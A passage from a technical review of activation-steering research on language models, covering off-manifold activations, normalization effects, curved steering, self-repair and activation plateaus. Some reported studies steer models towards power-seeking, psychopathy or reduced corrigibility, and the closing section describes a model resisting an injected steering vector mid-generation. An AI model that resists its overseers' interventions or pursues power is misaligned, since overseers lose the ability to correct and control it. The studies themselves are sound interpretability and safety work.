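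Venkatesh and Kurapath cite as further evidence that replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular one did. Simple geometry predicts this, because the replacement moves the stream about $\sqrt2$ times as far. If the logits responded linearly, adding the perpendicular vector would change them about 0.71 times as much as the replacement. The measured ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama.

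Their estimate that most directions have no effect on the output is also weak. They measured how much activations varied across 200 prompts, and 200 points can vary along at most 199 directions, no matter how many directions the later layers respond to. They acknowledge that they didn't check directly whether later layers ignore the directions with little variation.

The logical point still holds despite these problems, and it explains why Shih and colleagues varied the next move instead of relying on a single answer. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to cases where nobody knows the hidden variable in advance. The researchers let a state form, choose several possible next operations only afterwards, and compare states by the responses that follow. In a blind test on 16 models with known internal structures, the method identified 14 correctly.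 Its conclusions still depend on which operations the researchers try, because two states that respond alike to all of them could respond differently to an untried one.

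## Geometric tests: strong steering, unnatural activations and saturation

Shih and colleagues' function vectors worked only when they were many times longer than the natural change. After such a large addition, the activation may no longer resemble anything the model produces from ordinary text. Researchers often call such activations "off-manifold" and blame them for the incoherent text that strong steering causes. But the term covers three different claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

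### What "off-manifold" can mean

| Claim about an activation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Unreachable: no prompt produces exactly this activation | Search for a prompt that does |
| Atypical: ordinary inputs rarely produce anything near it | Measure its distance to the nearest activations in a large natural sample, and compare this with the usual distance between neighbors in the sample |
| Mishandled: later layers turn it into worse output | Run the rest of the model and measure loss, coherence or accuracy |

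Later layers can process an activation normally even if no prompt can produce it. A model with a limited context accepts a finite number of prompts, so it can produce only a finite number of activations at a given layer. If we add a vector of length 0.000001 to a natural activation of length 50, the result is almost certainly a vector that no prompt can produce. But the later layers compute continuous functions, so the output barely changes.

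An atypical activation does not necessarily harm the output either. Doubling the final residual stream takes it far from anything that text produces, but the last RMSNorm layer undoes the change, so the output stays the same. Shih and colleagues' oversized function vectors probably also produced atypical activations, yet they raised the log-odds of the right answers. Conversely, text can produce an activation that is then copied from a recipe into a chemistry question, but the copied activation will probably spoil the answer.

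### Why no prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost always produces unreachable activations. Let $r$ be the activation that receives the vector $v$, $r'$ the activation that some other prompt produces without steering, and $\Theta$ all the model's weights. The proof uses the function

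$$g(\Theta,v)=\lVert r'-(r+v)\rVert^2$$

which is zero only if the other prompt reproduces the steered activation exactly.

A transformer with smooth activation functions such as GELU is real-analytic in its weights, meaning it equals its own Taylor series around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting, such as a line in a plane. The function $g$ isn't zero everywhere, because at $v=0$ it measures the difference between two prompts' activations, which an earlier proof showed is almost never zero. A random vector therefore has zero probability of matching any one prompt. Since there are only countably many prompts, the probability of matching at least one of them is also zero.

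Steering vectors aren't random, so Mishra and colleagues give a separate proof for mean-difference vectors. The proof requires at least two texts in each group, because with one text per group, $v$ would equal $r_1-r_2$, and adding it to $r_2$ would give exactly $r_1$, which a prompt does produce. They also prove that if a vector is chosen to match another prompt's activation, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

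The proofs assume that the model's initial weights came from an ordinary random distribution, that training took a finite number of steps, and that the computer stores exact real numbers. Real hardware rounds numbers, so it can store two different activations as the same value. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover rounding, though their experiments gave the same result in a model with 4-bit weights.

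The theorem holds for vectors of any length, so it can't explain why strong steering damages text and weak steering usually doesn't. A vector too short to change a single word produces unreachable activations, as does one that turns the text into nonsense. The theorem also doesn't show whether some prompt produces nearly the same activation, a question Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

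### What the search for matching prompts adds

The experiments go beyond the theorem by measuring distances. They used three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, two steering vectors (one for refusal and one for a persona) and ten prompts for each vector. An algorithm called SipIt tried each token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produced the given activation, then fixed that token and moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token in every case, and even the closest candidate's activation was far from the steered one.

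Mishra and colleagues then made the algorithm accept the closest token at each position. In most cases this gave back the original prompt exactly, and it did so even at high steering strengths. Simple geometry explains when this happens. Another activation $h'$ is closer to $h+\alpha v$ than $h$ is only if

$$2\alpha\,v^{\top}(h'-h)>\lVert h'-h\rVert^2$$

so $v$ has to point substantially towards $h'$. The result suggests that the vectors didn't point towards any of the alternatives tested, which all had the same length as the original prompt.

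But if the original activation is still the closest to the steered one, the distance between them is the length of the added vector. For a vector added at one layer, the measured gap therefore mostly reflects how strongly the researchers steered. The gap would be better evidence of atypical activations if they had compared it with the usual distance between activations from similar natural prompts.

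In another test, they put up to 64 examples of the steered behavior before the prompt. With many examples, the unsteered model began to show the behavior, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. This suggests that prompting and steering produce similar behavior through different internal states. However, many examples also change the activations in ways unrelated to the behavior, which would increase the total distance anyway. Measuring the change along $v$ alone would separate the two effects.

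Mishra and colleagues present this as a challenge to Bigelow and colleagues' account that examples and steering both add to the log-odds of a belief. But the two findings are compatible, because very different activations can give the same log-odds.

### A single neuron under increasing steering

A single MLP neuron can illustrate how strong steering could cause damage. The neuron uses the GELU function, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that input. Suppose the text gives the neuron an input of −2, and the steering vector adds 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$. If we ignore normalization for now, the total input is $-2+0.5\alpha$.

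| $\alpha$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Output | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 |

The neuron behaves as if it had a threshold. Its output stays within about 0.12 of its starting value over the first four units of $\alpha$, then rises by nearly 2 over the next four. The value of $\alpha$ at which this rise begins depends on the input from the text.

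A linear prediction from $\alpha=0$ fails here. GELU slopes slightly downwards at −2, so the output initially falls by 0.043 per unit of $\alpha$. Extending that line to $\alpha=8$ predicts an output of −0.39, which has the wrong sign. A Jacobian computed without steering has the same problem for every neuron that starts below its threshold. The average slope between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=8$ is +0.25, which gives the right total change. Cheng and colleagues averaged gradients over ten steering strengths for the same reason.

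Stronger steering also activates neurons unrelated to the vector. Suppose the layer has 10,000 such neurons, each with an input of −2 from the text. The vector's contributions to their inputs, per unit of $\alpha$, are random numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| $\alpha$ | 8 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the relevant neuron | 1.95 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Unrelated neurons with a positive input | 0 | about 230 | about 1,590 |

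To cross zero, an unrelated neuron would need a contribution five standard deviations above the mean at $\alpha=8$, but only one at $\alpha=40$. Each neuron that crosses zero writes its own output direction to the residual stream, and ordinary text may never activate these neurons in that combination. Later layers can then mishandle the resulting mixture because they didn't encounter it in training.

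Real neurons start from different inputs, so recruitment is more gradual. RMSNorm also limits how far a neuron's input can rise. It multiplies the whole input vector by one positive factor, so it doesn't change the value of $\alpha$ at which the neuron's input crosses zero. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the stream and reaches a relative strength of 1 at $\alpha=8$, the neuron's input there is 1.41 instead of 2, and its output is 1.30. The input can't exceed 4, however large $\alpha$ becomes. GELU keeps growing for large inputs, so the plateau in this example comes entirely from normalization.

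### Preference and utility

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the intended effect of steering and its damage on the same scale. They steered two chat models, Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 14. They used questions about psychopathy and power-seeking, and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. Each question $q$ came with two prepared answers: $A_p$, which expresses the concept, and $A_n$, which expresses its opposite.

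They assume that the probability of each answer is the product of the probability of giving a valid answer at all and the probability of preferring that side. Writing $s$ for the sum of the two answers' probabilities, this gives two measures:

$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P(A_p\mid q)}{P(A_n\mid q)},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Suppose the two answers start with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.18. If steering reverses these to 0.18 and 0.02, preference rises from −2.2 to 2.2 and utility stays at −1.4. If stronger steering gives 0.009 and 0.001, preference is still 2.2 but utility has fallen to −4.6, because the model now puts nearly all its probability on something else.

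Utility is an imperfect test of whether later layers mishandle an activation. The measure includes only the two prepared texts, so a fluent answer in different words also counts as lost utility.

The preference curves were almost linear in $\alpha$ at low strengths, changed slope in a transitional region, and flattened at high strengths. Preference is measured in log-odds, so the flattening can't come from the S-curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. Utility was highest near $\alpha=0$, fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, and eventually leveled off. Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they changed the model's weights by different amounts instead of adding a vector.

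### The validity-decay formula

They explain these curves with a manifold. Natural activations, they assume, lie close to a low-dimensional region, and later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. Their measure of this reliability, called validity, is

$$D(\alpha)=\left(1+\frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the region, $L$ sets how far it can go before validity drops, and $p$ sets how steeply validity then falls. Positive and negative steering each have their own $\alpha_0$, $L$ and $p$. Preference and utility then follow

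$$\text{preference}=(k\alpha+c)\,D(\alpha)+b,\qquad \text{utility}=c'\,D(\alpha)+b'$$

where $k$ is the effect per unit of steering and the other letters are constants. Utility has no $k\alpha$ term because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector is roughly perpendicular to the direction for utility. Each curve also has its own fitted version of $D$.

For mean-difference vectors, the formulas accounted for an average of 97% to 98% of the variation in preference and 98% of the variation in utility. Most fits for trained vectors and weight changes were about as good.

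However, a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The preference formula has nine adjustable parameters, and the curves are smooth. On separate test questions, Xu and colleagues refitted the formula instead of using the old fit to predict the new curves. The formula also fits vectors that hardly work, such as Gemma's mean-difference vector for the psychopathy questions, which raised accuracy only from 50% to 53%. The formula still accounted for 97% of the variation in that vector's preference curve. Most importantly, Xu and colleagues inferred $D$ from output probabilities and didn't measure how far any activation was from natural ones.

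### The same curve from normalization

Normalization alone can produce exactly these formulas. Let $h_{\perp}$ be the part of the stream perpendicular to $v$. Then

$$\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert^2=\lVert h_{\perp}\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2,\qquad \alpha_0=-\frac{h^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

RMSNorm divides by this length. Suppose the log-odds are a linear function of the normalized stream, with weights $w$ that include the gain. Then

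$$\sqrt d\,\frac{w^{\top}(h+\alpha v)}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}=(k\alpha+c)\left(1+\frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-1/2},\qquad L=\frac{\lVert h_{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

This is Xu and colleagues' preference formula with $p=\tfrac12$ and $b=0$. If $w$ is perpendicular to $v$, $k$ is zero and the result is their utility formula. But the constants have a different meaning here. The stream is shortest at strength $\alpha_0$, and $L$ depends only on the lengths of $h_\perp$ and $v$. The derivation doesn't use the location of any other activation.

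The fitted value of $p$ could help distinguish the two explanations. At high strengths, the term $k\alpha D(\alpha)$ is proportional to $\alpha^{1-2p}$. Preference levels off at $k\sqrt L+b$ if $p$ is ½, rises to a peak and then falls towards $b$ if $p$ is larger, and keeps growing if $p$ is smaller.

A real model has dozens of normalization layers with nonlinear layers between them, so its curves needn't have $p=\tfrac12$ even if no manifold is involved. The derivation shows only that the shape of the curve can't establish the manifold explanation. A stronger test would compare vectors of the same length and angle to the stream, some leading to regions where natural activations are common and others to regions where they are rare. A single normalization step would shrink the original stream equally in both cases, but if the manifold explanation is right, the vectors leading to rare regions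 should do more damage.

### Straight and curved paths between weekdays

Days of the week are a more direct test because their natural activations have a known shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tested Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers averaged the last token's activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through these averages, using the 64 directions along which the activations varied most. They did the same for months, which also form a loop, and for letters and ages, which form open curves.

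The output distributions formed a loop too, because most of the remaining probability went to the neighboring days. When the answer was Friday, for example, it went mostly to Thursday and Saturday. Distances along the activation loop had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output loop for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The correlations were lower for straight-line distances between activations, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

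To steer from one day to another, the researchers replaced the activation with 50 successive points between the two days' averages, along either a straight line or the curve. On the curved path, probability moved through the days in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle a token unrelated to the task was sometimes more likely than any single answer. The table shows the outputs' total deviation from the natural output curve along each path.

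| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, Monday and Thursday would be 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight path between them would be only 22% as far from the center as any day. That distance is the length of the part of the activation that separates the days, so at the midpoint the model would have much less to distinguish one day from another.

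The researchers also worked in reverse, choosing a path along the natural output curve and optimizing the activations to produce it, starting from a straight line. The activations moved towards the natural activation curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to that curve, the optimized paths scored between 0.47 and 0.78 on the four tasks, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. The link between natural activations and natural outputs therefore doesn't depend only on the researchers' choice of path.

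Part of the difference between the straight-path and curved-path results, however, could come from how much of the activation each method overwrote. The straight path replaced the whole activation, while the curved path replaced only its 64 fitted components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, had the opposite mismatch on the same four tasks. Their curved paths, learned from differences between output distributions, replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while their baselines replaced only 64 components.

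At the end of the path, Oozeer and colleagues' method made the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as the better baseline did, but they attribute part of this to the extra overwriting. Along the path, its outputs were more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. They claim only that a useful approximation of a smooth manifold can be learned, not that a true one exists.

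The experiments with straight paths differ from ordinary steering in two other ways. They replace the prompt's activation instead of adding to it, and they score every point along the path. A researcher who wants the model to answer "Thursday" cares only about the end of the path, where the straight and curved paths nearly meet. The results show that a straight path can pass through unnatural states on the way, but not that adding a vector leads to a bad final state.

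### Does the best direction depend on the region?

If natural activations lie on a curved surface, the direction from one behavior to its opposite could vary across that surface. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this at layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B. They clustered the activations for answers that lacked corrigibility, then computed a mean-difference vector from each cluster to the matching corrigible answers. The cluster vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the overall mean-difference vector and formed groups of their own.

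Some of this variation could come from how the clusters are formed. A cluster contains activations that lie unusually far to one side, and their corrigible partners will tend to be closer to the average. The difference between them then partly points back towards the average, even if the same behavioral direction works everywhere. A fairer test would form the clusters from other information, such as the topic of the question.

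Their steering method maps each activation into a space of polynomial features, adds a fixed vector there, and maps the result back. The same vector can therefore change different activations in different directions and by different amounts. The table gives the largest increase in the probability of the targeted answer, in percentage points, for this method and for ordinary linear steering.

| Model and method | Corrigibility | Power-seeking | Self-awareness | Wealth-seeking |
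|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, linear | 21 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, curved | 17 | 47 | 24 | 28 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, linear | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, curved | 93.4 | 14.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 |

Curved steering did better than a single vector in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was corrigibility in Llama, where Raval and colleagues showed that the direction varies by region. A single vector therefore does not always perform worse when the direction varies.

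When the models wrote their own answers in a humorous, rude, excited or sad style, linear steering scored higher in four of the eight comparisons, curved steering in three, and the two tied in one. In Llama, linear steering raised the rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100, and curved steering raised it by 26.1.

Raval and colleagues also report that activation space is curved, based on the ratio of the shortest distance along a learned surface to the straight-line distance. But they measure the distance along the surface in activation space and the straight-line distance in a compressed version of that space. Unless the two spaces have the same scale, a flat surface could also give a ratio well above 1. Variation in the ratio across regions would be better evidence of curvature than its size.

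### Why straight additions often work at moderate strength

A straight step tangent to a smooth surface moves away from it slowly at first. On a circle of radius 10, a tangent step of length 1 ends 0.05 outside the circle, a step of 5 ends 1.2 outside, and a step of 10 ends 4.1 outside. For small steps, doubling the length roughly quadruples the deviation. Raval and colleagues saw the same pattern with artificial data on spheres. Linear and curved steering performed similarly at low curvature, but linear steering fell behind as curvature and strength increased.

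Language models also tolerate moderate additions. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, preference changed almost linearly with steering strength at low strengths. Utility stayed near its maximum over a narrow range of strengths, and a small addition sometimes raised it slightly. A well-trained straight vector can be very effective. Their own training method, which rewards both preference and utility, produced a single vector that raised Gemma's accuracy on the psychopathy questions from 50% to 99% and its power-seeking score from 1.87 to 3.62 out of 4. Using the same method to change the weights of one layer gave 100% and 3.59.

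These results show that a researcher may not need to know the curve, but not that the concepts are linear. Curvature matters more for large changes and for intermediate values, such as the days between Monday and Thursday. Weekdays and ages have a known order, which a researcher can use to work out where the curve should go. Sycophancy and refusal don't, and the weekday paper leaves behaviors like these to future work.

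## Damage and perturbation experiments: how later layers absorb a change

Language models tolerate moderate additions to the residual stream, possibly because later layers offset part of the disturbance. Researchers first saw this in damage experiments rather than steering experiments, when they removed one component's output and the model's prediction changed less than they expected.

### Measuring self-repair

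A component's direct effect on a token is the amount that its output adds to the token's logit along the residual stream. If nothing else responded, removing the component would lower the logit by exactly that amount. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change and this expected one:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed component's direct effect. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the right token. Removing the head changes its direct effect by −2, but the logit falls by only 0.8. The self-repair is −0.8 − (−2) = 1.2, so the rest of the model restored 60% of the loss. If the logit had fallen by 3 instead, the result would be −1, because later layers that relied on the head had made the damage worse.

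In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers respond to a change in an earlier one, using a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with the same layer's output on other prompts. They then recorded how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top-ranked next token.

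For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less harm than its direct effect predicted. In the examples shown, a later attention layer increased its contribution after an earlier one was removed, a response named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the leading token's logit in the undamaged model, lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was missing. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. The lost direct effect best predicted the response for removals at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variation and almost all of the response came from MLPs.

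DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout caused self-repair.

### Repair of single attention heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of one head at a time on ordinary text with that head's output on unrelated text. For the Pythia models and two sizes of GPT-2, they used a million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. Self-repair occurred for many later heads in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly. For the same head, later computation could restore almost nothing on one token and more than was lost on another. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor predictor of self-repair on a particular prompt.

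Part of the repair requires no response from any layer. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, so the last normalization enlarges what remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the factors it divides by before and after the removal, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 of a token's logit of 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

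Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect averages around 30% across many layers. Their list of key findings describes the figure as a possible share of the self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect. For the head that contributed 2, 30% would be 0.6, or half of the 1.2 restored. They also limited each value to between 0 and 100%, and they advise treating the result as a rough indication.

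Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. For one head in Llama 7B, the most active of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

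However, the strongest neurons varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, and their changes partly cancelled out.

### What removal experiments imply about steering

These results don't show that later layers would cancel an added vector, because each mechanism responds differently to an addition.

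| Mechanism | When a researcher removes a component | When a researcher adds a vector |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: a later layer reads a direction and writes part of its negative | There is less to erase, so the loss shrinks | The layer erases part of the vector, if it reads that direction |
| Backup: a later layer acts when an expected signal is missing | The layer takes over the missing work | Nothing is missing, so there is no reason to respond |
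| Final normalization | The stream usually gets shorter, which enlarges the remaining logits | The stream usually gets longer, which shrinks the text's contribution |

Only erasure would directly counteract a steering vector. The measured 70% combines erasure with backup, so it can't be used to estimate how much of a vector survives. The corresponding quantity for steering is the reprocessed effect on a logit, which has the opposite sign to the direct effect when later layers absorb the vector.

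In a small test, Rushing and Nanda also added an attention head's output to the residual stream that feeds the same head, then ran the model again. In one GPT-2 Medium head, adding three times the original output reduced the head's direct effect, and the reduction was proportional to the amount added. Other heads wrote more in response, so heads differ in whether they weaken or strengthen an added vector. However, the test added only a head's own output, and a steering vector may not resemble anything that a later head detects.

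In Shih and colleagues' later-subtraction test, function vectors had to stay in the residual stream through most of the remaining blocks to keep working, so later layers hadn't quickly erased them. But in *Stories in Space*, the shift produced by steering at a single layer did disappear. Whether later layers absorb a steering vector therefore seems to depend on the vector and the task.

### Plateaus around natural activations

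Other experiments perturb an activation by gradually increasing amounts. Many find an activation plateau, a range of small perturbations over which the output barely changes. This differs from saturation, which appears at high steering strength.

In their *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated an early activation of GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping its length constant. When the activation came from real text, they could rotate it by about 40° before the output changed much. Adding a perpendicular steering vector 0.84 times as long as the activation causes the same rotation. When they started from an artificial activation with the same average and covariance as real ones, the output changed as soon as they began rotating it.

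An activation can also resemble a natural one in other ways and still have no plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions. These synthetic activations lacked the plateaus that real ones have.

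In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with each of 50 evenly spaced points on the line from one prompt's activation to another's. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". As the replacement moved along the line, the residual stream after the last layer stayed close to the first prompt's result, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. When the last words were "mist" and "dust", which lead to similar continuations, the change was nearly linear.

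Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, where different activations lead to nearly the same output. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models had almost none. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

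In a small Qwen model, hundreds or thousands of MLP gates switched sign on the way from one prompt to the other, but the output usually jumped only once. So a neuron can cross its threshold without visibly changing the output.

### How layers build a plateau

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large by interpolating between prompts that differed only in the last token. The plateaus grew flatter and the jump between them sharper with each layer. This can happen if every layer pulls each point slightly towards the nearer end. For example, if $x$ is the position between two activations, from 0 to 1, every layer could change it to $3x^2-2x^3$.

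| Starting position | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| After two layers | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| After three layers | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.997 |

No single layer has a sharp threshold, but after three layers the point that started at 0.2 is almost back at 0.

To find which component causes the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim held the outputs of either the attention layers or the MLPs at their average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus. The MLPs' outputs were also most sensitive to their inputs near the jump. A version of the model that other researchers had trained further to work without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves. So plateaus don't require normalization, although it may still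 contribute to them in models that have it.

These experiments changed only the last token, which limits what attention could do. A vector added at every position also changes the keys and values at earlier tokens, so attention might absorb more of the change.

### Would a plateau hide weak steering?

If a prompt's activation is on a plateau, a weak steering vector would barely change the output, and a slightly stronger one could change it suddenly. This seems to conflict with the results of Bigelow et al. and Xu et al., who found that log-odds change almost linearly with steering strength when the strength is low.

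Part of the conflict comes from how researchers measure the output. Heimersheim and Mendel used the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions, which grows with the square of a small change. If two answers start out equally likely, shifting their log-odds by 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.005, and shifting them by 2 gives 0.43. A shift 10 times as large gives a divergence 87 times as large, so even a perfectly linear response looks flat at first. This can't explain the whole conflict, because artificial activations showed no such flat start under the same measure, and Janiak and colleagues found jumps in the distance between final activations and in the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions.

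Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, and such averages can also hide jumps. Suppose ten prompts have thresholds at $\alpha=1,2,\dots,10$, and each prompt's log-odds rise by 5 when $\alpha$ reaches its threshold. The average then rises by 0.5 per unit of $\alpha$, which looks like a straight line even though no prompt responds linearly.

The response also depends on which layer is changed. Most plateau experiments intervene in the first few layers, so almost the whole network can flatten the response, but researchers usually steer in the middle layers. In a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, Janiak and colleagues still found a jump when they intervened after layer 7, but it was smoother than after layer 1. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found weaker plateaus when fewer layers followed the intervention. A vector added in a middle layer should therefore show less of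 a threshold than one added near the input.

### Steering directions compared with random ones

The direction of the change may also matter. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output responded earlier when they moved an activation towards another real activation than when they moved it in a random direction. But Heimersheim later became less confident in this result. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, he and Lee found that another apparent anomaly disappeared when they chose better random directions as the baseline, and he thinks the same baseline effects may explain much of the difference he and Mendel found.

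*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) revisits how later layers absorb a change, using steering-type vectors. It starts from the theory that models store more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature causes small false readings of others. To compute reliably, later layers would have to suppress these false readings but still respond to real features.

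The theory predicts that a change along one feature direction should have more effect than an equally large change spread over two. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned activations at layer 2 towards one direction, another direction, or a mixture. They defined the breaking angle as the rotation at which the response near the output reached a fixed threshold. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the breaking angles for the two directions alone, the angle $\alpha$ for a mixture follows

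$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^{p}+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^{p}=1$$

where $\varphi$ sets the proportions of the mixture and $p$ is fitted to the data. At $p=2$, mixtures get no special treatment. At higher values, the model responds less to a mixture than to either direction alone. The table gives the average $p$ for pairs of directions in Gemma 2 9B.

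| Type of direction | Average $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Frequently active SAE feature | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Direction optimized for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Mean difference between random pairs of texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal component of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random direction | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

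The concepts included gender, wealth, sentiment and different languages. The result held for mean differences in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also held when the researchers added the vector as in ordinary steering, without keeping the activation's length constant. When they rotated the concept directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily to about 2.

The median $p$ for concept directions, 2.3, gives nearly the same result as $p=2$. If each direction alone needs a rotation of 30°, an equal mixture needs 31.5° at $p=2.3$ and 30° at $p=2$. In a toy network whose true features the researchers knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell when they used slightly wrong directions. They therefore think the true value for language models may be higher than the measured one.

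The exponent also doesn't measure how flat the plateau is. The threshold was half the largest response along the less responsive direction, so a response that rose in a straight line would cross it too. The experiment supports the claim that later layers treat mean-difference vectors differently from random ones, but not the claim that a weak steering vector has no effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus may not come from error correction. Later layers could instead map slightly unnatural activations back towards natural ones.

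### When later layers convert the vector instead

Later layers can also transform a vector's effect, which makes its original direction less important. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, observed this in a Gemma 2 9B model they had fine-tuned to report injected concepts. They added a concept vector at layer 28 and measured the difference between the steered and unsteered streams at each later layer.

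For 18 concepts left out of training, these differences gradually turned towards a shared direction, and their cosine with it rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41. A fixed matrix plus a constant vector, fitted on other concepts, predicted the final differences with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for a rescaled copy of the original vector. Much of this accuracy probably comes from the constant, since predicting the shared direction for every concept would already give a cosine of about 0.75.

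Adding the predicted difference at layer 41 made the model report an injection with a probability of about 0.50, the same as steering at layer 28. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave only 0.33. The layers between 28 and 41 had therefore produced a signal that the vector didn't contain. A similar map reached a cosine of 0.79 in the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably didn't create this kind of conversion from scratch. Someone who measures only the original direction could mistake such a conversion for absorption.

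### Returning to the topic during generation

Steering can also lose its effect over the course of a text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain topics such as how to calculate probabilities, and steered every generated token with an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, with a feature for body positions, Llama 3.3 70B began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, although the vector was still being added.

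They call this endogenous steering resistance. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt for relevance out of 100. For each feature, they set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged 30. They counted a response as resistant if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

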